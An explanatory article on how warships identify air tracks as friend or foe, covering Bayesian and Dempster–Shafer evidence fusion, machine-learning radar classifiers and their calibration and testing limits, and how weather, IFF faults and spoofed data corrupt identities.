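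In an example with made-up sensor figures, 90% of aircraft were friendly and hitting a friend carried the heaviest penalty. The best rule under those assumptions labelled only 13% of enemies "hostile", another 65% "unknown, assumed enemy" and 9% "friend". It labelled fewer than one friend in a thousand "hostile". When the share of friends rose to 99%, the best rule never used the "hostile" label.

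The strongest evidence of an enemy, in which none of the four sources supports a friend and three actively indicate an enemy, is 270 times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. If 90% of aircraft are friends, Ralston's losses require a ratio of at least 81 to label an aircraft hostile. If 99% are friends, they require 891. An aircraft with the strongest evidence against it would then have a 73% chance of being hostile, which is not enough to justify the label. This is sensible late in a successful air campaign, if friends really do make up 99% of the traffic. If the enemy has been holding aircraft back for a surprise attack, the same rule would make the defenders slow to react.

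Ralston expects intelligence staff to estimate the priors and commanders to judge the losses, partly subjectively. The sensors' error rates are the hardest numbers to get, since performance varies with range, height and viewing angle, and tests cannot cover every case. Ralston suggests a panel of experts as a stopgap.

Stroscher and Schneider are less concerned about imprecise numbers. Their feasibility study found no problem with them, provided that the sensors were known and contributed at least something to identification. This is believable for strong evidence. If an aircraft without the key had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a valid encrypted reply, one that did reply would be about 99.9% likely to be a friend, whether the prior probability of an enemy was 2% or 20%. It is much less believable for a silent aircraft on a closing course, the kind of track for which a crew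 most needs help, because the same change in the prior raises the probability of an enemy from 27% to 82%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Weak evidence can be useful if there is enough of it. Ralston added three more mediocre sources to the original four: compliance with airspace procedures, point of origin and hostile action. When the rule was set to identify half the enemies, the share of friends wrongly declared hostile fell from about 1% to 0.2%.

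This gain requires the sources to be independent. Two reports are independent, in the sense that matters here, if their joint probability for each class is the product of their separate probabilities:

$$P(D_1, D_2 \mid B) = P(D_1 \mid B)\,P(D_2 \mid B)$$

The multiplication in the NATO process relies on the assumption that, once the aircraft's true class is known, one report gives no further help in predicting the other.

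Suppose a second ship also reports that the aircraft in the example is closing, but its report comes from the first ship's radar and so adds no new information. If the software treats the report as new evidence, it multiplies by the likelihoods for a closing course twice. The probability that the aircraft is an enemy rises from 27% to 72%, and the break-even ratio of losses falls from 2.75 to 0.39. The software would then advise the crew to fire even if they thought hitting a friend was twice as bad as missing an attacker.

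A single radar can cause the same problem. An aircraft that is closing on one sweep will almost certainly be closing on the next. If the software counted each sweep as separate evidence, four sweeps would raise the probability of an enemy to 99%. In Bodenmüller's account, a source can combine several attempts into one declaration before the software looks up any likelihoods. This should help prevent the problem.

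Two signs can also be dependent because they share a cause. Battle damage or an electrical failure, for example, can silence both a friend's transponder and its radio. Software that assumes the two silences are independent would treat that friend as far more suspicious than it should. A faulty interrogator on the ship could make every friend appear silent at once.

When ships exchange finished identities, they can also count the prior twice. Suppose one ship knows only that the aircraft did not reply, and another knows only that it is closing. Using the same priors, the first ship calculates a 5% chance that the aircraft is hostile, and the second calculates 9%. Multiplying their probabilities for each class and rescaling the results to total 100% gives a 1.7% chance that it is hostile, but the correct figure is still 27%. The combined figure is too low because both ships had already allowed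 for enemies being rare.

*Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy* gives the correction. For $M$ independent sources that share a prior $p_i$ for class $i$, the combined probability is proportional to

$$p_i^{\,1-M} \prod_{m=1}^{M} P_m(i)$$

With two sources, this means dividing by the prior once, which brings the answer back to 27%. A ship can only do this if it knows what prior the other ship used. Link 16 sends the finished identity, and Bodenmüller points out that the receiving ship cannot see what that identity was based on. The NATO process therefore favours exchanging likelihood vectors, which describe the evidence before anyone has applied a prior. To keep messages short, ships can agree on a list of vectors in advance and send only a reference to one.

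To combine two reports from one radar, the receiving ship needs to know where each report came from and how strongly the reports depend on each other, in addition to their likelihood vectors. Ten sources with two possible readings each need ten probabilities per class if they are independent, but 1,023 if they can depend on each other in any way. Peri (2001) explains in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* that engineers usually assume independence because they have data on each measurement separately but none on how the measurements occur together. The 2009 edition of the NATO standard has a chapter on handling dependencies.

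### Leaving the question open

A Bayesian has to divide all the probability among the individual classes. Suppose an ESM receiver recognises a radar that both neutral and hostile aircraft carry. If nothing else is known, a Bayesian would usually split the probability evenly between the two. Dempster–Shafer theory, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, allows the weight of the evidence to stay on the pair {neutral, hostile} until other evidence separates them.

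The theory calls this weight mass, written $m$, and the masses on all the sets add up to 1. Each possibility $A$ then has two values:

$$Bel(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad Pl(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \varnothing} m(B)$$

**Belief** adds up the mass that definitely supports $A$. **Plausibility** adds up all the mass that is compatible with $A$.

Suppose the receiver's report assigns 0.7 to {neutral, hostile} and the remaining 0.3 to the set of all three classes, in case the receiver has misread the signal. "Hostile" then has a belief of 0, because no evidence specifically supports it, and a plausibility of 1, because no evidence counts against it. A second source then tracks the aircraft back to an enemy airfield and assigns 0.6 to {hostile} and 0.4 to the set of all three classes.

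Dempster's rule combines them by multiplying each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigning the product to the classes their two sets share. {Hostile} gets $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, {neutral, hostile} gets 0.28, and the remaining 0.12 stays on the set of all three classes. "Hostile" now has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1, while "friend" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.12.

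The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much the evidence leaves open. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) gives an example in which "friend" has a belief of 0.16 and a plausibility of 0.73. A crew that saw only a single figure between the two might think the evidence was evenly balanced, when there was very little of it.

However, a range from 10% to 60% doesn't settle whether to fire if firing makes sense only above a 27% chance of an enemy. The **transferable belief model**, a later variant that Farrell adapts for identifying targets, therefore converts the masses into ordinary probabilities when someone has to decide. It divides the mass on each set equally among the set's members, so "hostile" in the example gets $0.6 + 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.78$. This reintroduces the even split that the theory initially avoided. The split also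 doesn't reflect how many neutrals and enemies there are, unless the software includes the prior as another piece of evidence.

Postponing the split does help when sensors classify targets at different levels of detail. One may identify a target only as an aircraft, while another can distinguish types of fighter. Farrell's method keeps each piece of evidence at its own level, then reports the most useful level. If three types of fighter are all likely, the display can show "fighter" instead of listing all three.

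Peri compared Bayesian and Dempster–Shafer classifiers in a simulation with four targets, each with two radar modes. In some cases the classifier had an accurate model of the signals, and in others it expected the wrong distribution. After five measurements, the Bayesian classifier was right 70% of the time on average across the four cases, and the Dempster–Shafer classifier was right 58% of the time. The Bayesian results varied more, with a spread of 36 percentage points against 19, and were worse than the Dempster–Shafer results in one of the mismatched cases.

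When engineers assigned the masses differently, the two methods performed identically if the model was accurate, and Dempster–Shafer did slightly better if it was not. How they turned the signals into masses therefore mattered at least as much as which theory they used. The test was too simple to settle which method is better at sea. Navies have used both. Peri names the Canadian Navy's CANEWS 2, an ESM system, as an operational example of Dempster–Shafer.

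### Two confident sources that disagree

Dempster's rule discards the products of sets that have nothing in common and scales up whatever is left. Zadeh (1986) questioned this rule in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, and a counterexample named after Zadeh shows what can go wrong.

In Farrell's version, one doctor thinks a patient has a 99% chance of a migraine and a 1% chance of a stroke. Another thinks it is 99% allergies and 1% stroke. A ship could face the same problem if an ESM receiver gave 99% to an airliner and 1% to a missile, while a radar classifier gave 99% to a fighter and 1% to a missile. The sources agree only on the missile, which gets $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$. The other 0.9999 of the mass is in conflict, so Dempster's rule discards it:

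$$m(\text{missile}) = \frac{0.0001}{1 - 0.9999} = 1$$

The software would classify the track as a missile with complete certainty, even though both sources assigned that a very low probability. Multiplying the same numbers as Bayesian likelihoods, with equal priors, gives the same result. On a warship, this mistake could deprive an aircraft of the protection of an identity check.

In the transferable belief model, the software leaves the conflicting mass on the empty set, which stands for "none of these". The missile keeps its mass of 0.0001 and the empty set gets 0.9999. Farrell interprets this as near certainty that the true answer is not on the list, and argues that both Bayesian and Dempster–Shafer methods can mislead because they always divide all the mass among the listed possibilities.

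The large figure on the empty set is a useful warning, but Farrell interprets it too narrowly. The aircraft could be of an unlisted type, but it could also be an airliner that the radar has misclassified, or the software could have attached a fighter's echo to an airliner's track. The warning can also be lost when the model converts masses into probabilities for a decision, because it divides them by $1 - m(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty set. Here the divisor is 0.0001, so the probability of a missile goes back to 100%. Unless the display shows the conflict alongside the probabilities, the crew will be no better off than with Dempster's rule.

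A Bayesian would reply that the inputs were wrong. The receiver's output gives a fighter a probability of exactly zero, and the classifier's output gives an airliner exactly zero. If both were infallible on those points, a missile would be the only possibility left and certainty would be correct. The model should allow for errors because real sensors make them.

Suppose that each source has a 1% chance of being worthless, and that a worthless source is equally likely to favour any of the three types. The receiver's figures for airliner, missile and fighter become roughly 0.983, 0.013 and 0.003, and the classifier's are the same in reverse order. Multiplying them and rescaling the results to total 100% gives an airliner and a fighter about 49% each and a missile less than 3%. Even this small allowance for error removes the absurd result, and the crew can see that one of the sources is probably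 wrong.

A Bayesian calculation can also include "something else" as a fourth possibility. On the same assumptions, this gets only about 0.1%, because both sources would have to be wrong, whereas only one would have to be wrong for the object to be an airliner or a fighter. The transferable belief model gave "something else" 99.99%. The results differ because the rule Farrell uses here to combine evidence assumes that both sources are reliable, and if they are, the answer must lie outside the list. Farrell has another rule for cases where at least one source is reliable but nobody knows which, and uses it for tracks that have crossed. Applied here, that rule would put 98% on "airliner or fighter", much like the Bayesian answer.

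The Bayesian reply is convincing if someone can estimate how often a sensor is wrong and what it would report about an object it has never detected before. Tests can provide the error rate, but the estimate for unfamiliar objects is largely guesswork. A measure of how much the evidence conflicts is therefore useful even in a Bayesian system, and the NATO process includes one.

Dezert–Smarandache theory, a further extension of Dempster–Shafer, includes rules that return each piece of conflicting mass to the possibilities that caused it, in proportion to their original masses. In the example, an airliner and a fighter would get almost 50% each and a missile 0.03%. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* tests such rules on a harder problem, in which the target could be any of 135 platforms and a simulated ESM receiver, 30% of the time,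 reports an emitter the target does not carry. Researchers are still developing these methods. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) adjusts how it combines beliefs as they diverge over time, and reports 93% accuracy in predicting intent. The method counts a target as hostile if its type is suitable and its behaviour is "attacking", so it could still mislabel a harmless aircraft that flies like an attacker.

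## What does machine learning add, and can it tell when it does not know?

Someone has to choose the thresholds in a doctrine statement, and anyone using Bayes' theorem has to estimate how often each kind of aircraft would produce each reading. This is manageable for an IFF reply, which is either valid or not, but much harder for a radar range profile, which can contain a thousand numbers, most of which change when the target turns. With machine learning, engineers collect examples whose true class they know, and software uses them to learn how to tell the classes apart.

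Radar researchers have used machine learning for years. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (Lang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than 600 papers, most from the previous five years. The simplest methods it describes are decision trees, which are if-then rules much like a ship's doctrine, except that software picks the thresholds. Neural networks can handle more complicated inputs but are harder for a person to check.

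### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A fairly small one that Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, trained to recognise drones has about 422,000. During training, the software feeds in an example of a known class, and the network produces a score $z$ for each class. A formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

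$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network gives a track scores of 4 for fighter, 2 for airliner and 1 for helicopter. Softmax turns these into 84%, 11% and 4%. During training, the software then calculates a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the softmax output for the true class. The loss is 0.17 if the track is a fighter and 2.2 if it is an airliner. The software adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, and goes through the whole set of examples many times. Engineers then measure accuracy on examples they kept out of training.

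The same procedure works on several kinds of radar data. A range profile can go straight into the network because it is already a list of numbers, each giving the echo strength in one slice of range.

Rotors and wings add extra frequencies to a radar echo, an effect called micro-Doppler. To show these frequencies, software cuts the signal into short overlapping pieces, measures the frequencies in each, and sets the results side by side. The resulting image has time along one axis and frequency along the other, and a rotor appears in it as a repeating pattern. This pattern helps tell small drones from birds, which reflect radar about as strongly, according to *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements*.

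Classifying a track by its motion needs no special radar mode, because the combat system already estimates every track's height, speed and course. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, divides each track into one-second pieces. One of its three classifiers takes each piece as a sequence of measurements, and the other two take summary figures, such as the average and spread of each measurement.

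### From echo to class scores

*JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from China's National University of Defense Technology, describes a network that recognises aircraft from range profiles even when interference overlaps the echo. The study used one dataset of 12 simulated aircraft types and another of 3 measured types.

The radar first compresses the returned signal into a profile, which the researchers pad to 1,024 range cells. The network's first layer slides filters seven cells wide along the profile. Training, not a human designer, sets the filters' weights, and each filter comes to respond to some local pattern, such as a sharp peak. The next layers shorten the profile and split it into two streams, one meant to carry the aircraft's echo and the other the interference. The network compares each stream with the sum of the two and weakens the parts that match the sum least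 closely.

The network then searches each stream at two scales. Narrow filters pick out individual reflecting points, while filters 127 cells wide respond to the outline of the profile. Another layer relates cells that are far apart, such as reflections from an aircraft's nose and tail. For each feature, the network adds together the average, the maximum and the spread along the profile, producing one short list of numbers for the whole target. Two final layers turn the list from the aircraft stream into one score per aircraft type, and softmax converts the scores to percentages. A separate output indicates which kinds of interference are present.

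The aircraft classifier's output has one place for each type in the training set and none for anything else. The numbers computed between input and output have no agreed meaning, so an investigator could not trace a mistake to a failed condition, as they could with a doctrine statement.

Measured radar profiles of aircraft are scarce. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) uses 5,661 of them, from five types of airliner. Even these data are partly artificial, because the researchers added the interference and noise with software.

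### What the experiments found

The experiments in the table cover all three kinds of input. The last, *Object Identification Under Known Dynamics* (2025), classifies drones from their motion.

| Experiment | Input and data | Classes | Accuracy | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brient and colleagues | Range profiles, measured | 100 individual ships, many of similar size | 74% from one profile plus the viewing angle | 64% without the angle |
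| Kulhandjian and Aslanyan | Micro-Doppler, simulated | Three types of drone, and birds | 91% | Close to guesswork at spotting two unfamiliar drones |
| *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* | Motion and echo strength, simulated | 8 types of aircraft and missile | 88% | 82% with heavy noise |
| *Object Identification Under Known Dynamics* | Motion | Types of drone | 96% on 300 new trajectories | Quadcopters and helicopters move alike |

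Of the four experiments, only the ship experiment clearly rests on measured echoes. Given a sequence of profiles, the networks were right 42% to 65% of the time without the viewing angle and 94% to 96% with it. The gain is suspiciously large because the 100 ships had only 24 different lengths. Brient and colleagues suspect that some ships appeared mostly at particular angles, so the networks could identify them from the angle itself. A ferry that always passes the radar on the same heading would be easy to recognise this way until it changed its route. The gain was much smaller on the 93 ships described earlier, which the radar had seen from a more even spread of angles.

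The Madras experiment is closest to a warship's problem, although it takes the viewpoint of a combat aircraft. The team simulated 4,000 tracks of 20 seconds each. Its classifiers had most trouble separating bombers from airliners and military helicopters from civilian ones, so the researchers let the software answer "bomber or airliner" when the evidence was balanced. When scoring whole tracks, they counted that answer as correct for either type. Admitting the doubt is better than guessing, but the scoring overstates the method's accuracy, and the crew still can't tell military from civilian aircraft, which is the distinction it most needs.

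The simulation also limits airliners to speeds of 75 to 105 metres per second, or about 145 to 205 knots. Airliners fly that slowly only around take-off and landing. One cruising at 240 metres per second would be outside the simulated range for airliners and well inside the one for fighters, so a classifier trained on these tracks could easily misclassify it. The noise test would not reveal this, because it added noise to tracks from the same simulation. Accuracy in that test fell gradually as the noise increased, from 87.5% to 82% at a level of 0.5 on the researchers' scale and 73% at 0.7.

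The classifier's 93% accuracy in predicting intent, mentioned earlier, mostly measures how well it reproduced the rule used to label its data. The researchers labelled a piece of track as an attack if its geometry met certain conditions, such as closing on the observer and pointing at it, and then gave the classifier those same conditions as inputs. Combining its answers over time with Dempster's rule lowered accuracy to 85%, because old evidence outweighed new evidence when behaviour changed. Restarting the combination after a sharp change returned accuracy to 93%, the same as the classifier achieved alone.

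The models in these experiments predict a target's type, such as "multi-role fighter", or its manoeuvre, such as "attacking", but none predicts allegiance. A network could learn to output "friend" and "enemy" from labelled examples of both. However, it would probably learn whatever separated the two sides in the recordings, such as their usual routes, which an opponent can change.

### Training on simulated targets

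Engineers simulate targets because they cannot record most of the aircraft they would like to recognise. A classifier trained on simulated targets can perform better in a test than it would at sea. A public data set called SAMPLE pairs measured radar images of ten military vehicles with simulated images of the same vehicles, so researchers can train on one set and test on the other. Its makers used detailed information about the measured vehicles to make the simulated images match the measured ones as closely as they could. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes such a close match as unlikely in operations, where a real vehicle may differ considerably from the computer model. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) points out that the training and test images also cover the same 70-degree range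 of viewing directions, so they do not test recognition from a new side.

Measured data can also be too clean. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison of 15 methods for classifying six types of drone by their radar echoes. The researchers measured the drones in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs the stray reflections a ship's radar cannot avoid.

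*Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* states that performance depends on training data that reflect the diversity of the real world. In *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026), for example, a network trained on a basic data set detected targets less well than a standard method with an adjustable threshold. After the researchers added distorted echoes and empty profiles to the training data, the network did clearly better overall. The standard method still detected more of the faint echoes, which at sea may come from the smallest and most distant targets.

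### Overconfident scores

The 84% that softmax gave the fighter in the earlier example is only a rescaled score, though it looks like a probability. A calibrated network would be right in 84% of the cases where it reports 84%. Modern networks usually report more confidence than their accuracy justifies, according to *MUSE* (2026), a study of radio sensing at millimetre wavelengths. The study's own network was overconfident on all four data sets.

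The usual fix, temperature scaling, is to divide every score by a constant before applying softmax. Engineers choose the constant that best fits a set of examples kept out of training. Dividing by 2 would lower the fighter's 84% to 63% and raise the airliner's 11% to 23%. In *MUSE*, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 45% to 70%. It takes very little computation. But it leaves the classes in the same order, so it cannot correct a wrong answer, and the constant suits only data like the examples used to choose it.

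Overconfidence can also come from the mix of training examples. Researchers often train on equal numbers of each class, as the Madras team did, or give rare classes extra weight, as Brient and colleagues did. This stops the network from failing to recognise rare classes, but it also builds in a false prior. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft gives a 90% chance of a missile. The evidence then favours a missile by 9 to 1. If only one track in 1,000 is a missile, the correct probability is just under 1%. Before combining the network's output with other evidence, the software has to replace the prior from the training data with the local one.

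### Objects outside the training set

Better calibration on known types does little to help a network classify an aircraft of a type it has never seen. Softmax still divides all of the probability among the known types, so the true type gets none. This is the open-set problem, and it is particularly troublesome for drones because new drone models appear all the time.

One remedy is a rejection threshold. The software measures how unusual an object looks compared with the training data and labels the object "unknown" if the result passes the threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar objects but also rejects more familiar ones.

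Kulhandjian and Aslanyan tested this on a racing drone and a six-rotor drone that they had left out of training. To get enough training images, they used a second network to generate artificial ones consistent with the physics of rotors. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar object as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and their method scored 0.557. In another run, with only the racing drone left out, it scored 0.245, so the software usually rated the unfamiliar drone as more normal than the familiar objects.

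If the unusualness scores of familiar and unfamiliar objects follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.557 that wrongly rejects 5% of familiar objects would catch only about 7% of unfamiliar ones. With an AUROC of 0.9, it would catch about 57% at the same false rejection rate.

The paper nevertheless calls physics-based images the key to open-set recognition. Its evidence is that the software sorted the two unfamiliar drones into separate groups almost perfectly. But the software did that just as well without artificial images, and sorting unfamiliar objects is little use to a crew unless the software has first identified them as unfamiliar. Each image also covered only about 20 milliseconds, no more than a quarter of one wingbeat for the simulated birds.

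Engineers can also train an ensemble, a group of classifiers, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. In the Madras experiment, three classifiers were right 74%, 76% and 81% of the time separately, and 84% when the software combined them. Running all three took little computing time, about 0.02 seconds for each second of track, but the combination was only three percentage points better than the best single classifier. If their errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been right about 87% of the time. Classifiers that learn from the same examples tend to have the same gaps, and they can all give the same wrong answer for an aircraft that was not in those examples.

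### A list of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction replaces the classifier's single answer with a list of classes that should include the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Engineers take a trained classifier and a calibration set of labelled examples it has not seen. For each example, they subtract the true class's score from 1, so a high result means the classifier did badly. They then find a cut-off that about 90% of the results do not exceed, with a small correction for the size of the set. For a new track, the software subtracts each class's score from 1 and lists the classes whose results are at or below the cut-off.

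If the cut-off is 0.93, the list includes every class that scores at least 7%. The track that scored 84% for fighter, 11% for airliner and 4% for helicopter would get the list "fighter or airliner". Long lists indicate doubt. In *MUSE*, lists designed to include the right answer 90% of the time did so 89% of the time, and contained 1.24 classes on average.

The attraction is a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on how good the classifier is. For a new track $X$ with true class $Y$, a list $C(X)$ and a permitted error rate $\alpha$,

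$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

However, this guarantee holds only on average, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Suppose 2% of tracks are missiles. The lists could omit "missile" every time one appeared and still reach 90% overall if they were right for 92% of the other tracks. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) warns that methods with such a guarantee can essentially ignore rare classes.

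Engineers can instead calculate a separate cut-off for each class. According to *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026), this makes the lists significantly longer for a calibration set of the same size. Engineers also need examples of every class in that set, such as at least 9 missile tracks to guarantee 90% for missiles, or 99 to guarantee 99%. With fewer, the software has to put "missile" on every list, including those for airliners.

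A small calibration set can make a predictor miss its target even when no class is rare. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that this happens to a considerable share of predictors calibrated on 100 examples. Under the standard assumptions, about 45% of them would include the right answer less than 90% of the time, and about 5% less than 85% of the time.

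The guarantee also assumes that new tracks resemble the calibration tracks, so a navy that calibrates its software on peacetime traffic has no guarantee in wartime. The lists also cannot include a type that is not among the classifier's classes.

If the software can detect that a classification is uncertain, the display has to show this to the operator. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an officer on a submarine uses software that cannot determine whether a vessel is civilian or military. The software shows its confidence in both labels and indicates that more information is needed. This design is sensible, but it is only a scenario, and it depends on both confidence figures being accurate.

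### Inputs that someone has designed to mislead

An opponent can look for inputs that a network misclassifies, and changes too small for a person to notice are sometimes enough to cause an error. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) tested attacks and defences at sea with autonomous vessels, because laboratory results often do not carry over to real conditions. They argue that most defences stop only one kind of attack, and that a model's confidence gives little indication of whether someone has manipulated its input.

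Walter and colleagues' own defence compares several sources, such as cameras, radar and AIS, because fooling all of them at once is harder than fooling one. At best, it reduced the loss from successful attacks by 35% when the attacker disturbed several inputs, and by 100% against misleading patches or false signals. They found that coordinated false signals could still fool a basic system that combined its sources, so they added further checks.

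### What navies have tried

In May 2021 the Royal Navy tried two AI tools on the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster during an exercise off Scotland with live supersonic missiles. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*, Startle monitors the air picture and gives operators recommendations and alerts, while Sycoiea ranks the threats and suggests how to deal with them. In the Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021), a sailor aboard Lancaster said the software helped him identify missile threats "more quickly than usual".

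Neither account gives an error rate for missiles or harmless aircraft. Scott's *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of ‘ASD/FS-21'* describes the trial as a demonstration that let government scientists evaluate the tools and collect data to improve them. Missiles are far more common on an exercise range than on an ordinary patrol, so even a good result there would not show how often the software raises false alarms.

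By 2023, the US Navy was developing decision aids for its future Integrated Combat System (Eckstein, 2023, *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'*). It later tested AI-powered sonar during the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). In September 2026, the Pentagon was still seeking AI to reduce the confusion of missile defence (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*).

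*Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (Naval Today, October 2026) describes the project closest to operational use, a planned installation on warships in service. However, detecting vessels is a different task from identifying aircraft. None of these reports describes a learned classifier that labels air tracks on an operational warship. Navies may have one and keep it secret, in which case outsiders cannot judge its error rate.

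### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a navy tests a classifier in $n$ independent trials and it makes no errors. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

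If a classifier makes no errors in $n$ trials, the navy can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about $3/n$, which is 1% after 300 trials. One error raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. Showing with the same confidence that the classifier makes fewer than one error in a million encounters would take 3 million trials without an error. The Patriot batteries of 2003 may have had millions of encounters with friendly aircraft in a single war.

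The trials also have to be independent, and large data sets often contain fewer independent cases than they seem to. The Madras test set has 800 tracks, which the researchers cut into 16,000 one-second pieces. If the software had classified every piece correctly, we could put the error rate below 0.02% by counting pieces, but only below 0.4% by counting tracks. The second figure is fairer, because one second of a flight is much like the next. Similarly, 600,000 range profiles of 93 ships are weak evidence about any other ship.

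Trials on one kind of target also do not bound the error rate on another. Labelling a million airliners correctly would not show whether a classifier recognises missiles. If an exercise includes 20 missiles and the software identifies them all, it could still be missing up to 14% of missiles like those. Engineers can simulate millions more, but those trials would measure how well the software recognises simulated missiles, and an enemy may fire a type that the simulator's designers did not know about.

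## How do ambiguous or deceptive signals corrupt the label?

A fixed rule, a probability calculation and a neural network can each work as designed and still give a track the wrong label, because they all depend on the readings they receive. The air, the sea or the target's position can distort those readings, and so can faults in the ship's own equipment or interference by an opponent. These errors may look the same on a display, but they need different remedies. A radar ghost may vanish within a few sweeps, while a broken IFF set has to be repaired.

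### Weather, waves and geometry

Radar waves normally reach slightly beyond the visible horizon. When warm, dry air lies over cool, damp air at the sea surface, it can trap the waves in a layer called a duct and carry them much farther. The radar then receives echoes from objects far outside its usual range and may show them in the wrong place. Suppose a radar sends 1,000 pulses a second. The echo from a mountain 190 kilometres away returns after the next pulse has left, so the radar matches it to the later pulse and shows an object at 40 kilometres. Radars can detect this error by varying the interval between pulses, because the false object's displayed distance then jumps while a real object's does not.

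A duct can also leave a gap in coverage just above it. If an aircraft flies into the gap, the software may drop its track, along with the evidence the crew had gathered on it.

Waves also return radar echoes, and a tracker can join echoes from two waves into a single moving object. If the waves are a kilometre apart and their echoes arrive four seconds apart, the object appears to move at 250 metres per second, or about 490 knots, almost at sea level. Under the invented rules from the section on doctrine, the system would label it hostile if its path led close to the ship.

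The echo from a low-flying object reaches the radar both directly and by bouncing off the sea, an effect called multipath. As the object moves, the two echoes alternately reinforce and cancel each other, so the track can fade and return. Multipath also distorts height measurements. If the object is 30 metres above the water and 15 kilometres away, its reflection appears only about a quarter of a degree below it, which is too close for most radar beams to separate. The measured height can then swing from sweep to sweep, and a crew may think the object is diving when it is not.

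Small drones are hard to detect because they return weak echoes. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of range, so if a drone reflects a thousandth as much as an aircraft, the radar detects it at a range shorter by a factor of $1000^{1/4} \approx 5.6$. A radar that finds the aircraft at 200 kilometres would find the drone at about 36. Many drones also fly slowly enough to resemble birds, so a doctrine statement that drops slow, weak tracks to clear birds from the display may also drop drones.

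A short observation gives a poor estimate of a target's course. Suppose a radar measures bearing with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, which is about 210 metres sideways at a range of 40 kilometres. Two measurements taken four seconds apart then give the sideways speed with an error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 210}{4} \approx 74 \text{ metres per second}$$

After two radar sweeps, the course of an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second is uncertain by about 16 degrees, and its closest approach to the ship by about 6 nautical miles. That is too uncertain to apply the invented closing rule, which labels a fast, silent track "suspect" if it will pass within 5 nautical miles. If the measurements are 40 seconds apart, the uncertainty in closest approach falls to about two-thirds of a nautical mile.

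### Faults on the defender's side

Faulty IFF readings can give a track a false identity as well as remove a true one. A Mode 3/A code has four digits, sent as 12 pulses that are each either present or absent. If replies from two aircraft arrive at the same instant, the interrogator receives both sets of pulses, so the codes 1200 and 4032 would combine into 5232, which neither aircraft sent. A crew that looks up 5232 in the flight plans will find no flight, or the wrong one.

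A transponder's reply spreads in all directions, so a ship also receives replies to other ships' queries. The ship's interrogator calculates range from the time since its own query, so it calculates the wrong range for these stray replies. If another aircraft is at that range on the same bearing, the software may attribute the reply to that aircraft. Interrogators filter out most stray replies by requiring replies to repeat at a steady range over several queries.

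Large metal surfaces, such as a ship's mast or a nearby tanker, can reflect both an IFF query and its reply, so that an aircraft to the north also appears to the east. This ghost track has the same IFF code as the real aircraft and moves when it moves, which helps crews and software recognise it as false. It is most dangerous when an unidentified aircraft is flying to the east, because the software may give that aircraft the friendly aircraft's code.

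An aircraft's body can hide its transponder antenna from the ship during a turn, and the ship's mast can block the view in some directions. Repeated queries are then less informative than they seem. If a friendly aircraft failed to answer 5% of queries, each independently, all three queries in a set would fail only once in 8,000 sets. If one turn hides the antenna throughout, all three failures have the same cause and provide little more evidence than one failure.

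Old data can put a correct identity in the wrong place. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring…*, measured how often this happens with merchant ships' AIS broadcasts. They examined 966 million messages from 37,460 vessels off Korea in November and December 2024, when the South Korean military was reporting GPS jamming. For about 34% of the vessels, old messages reappeared with a new time. In one example, a ship moving at 7 metres per second seemed to jump back about 400 metres, to where it had been 57 seconds earlier.

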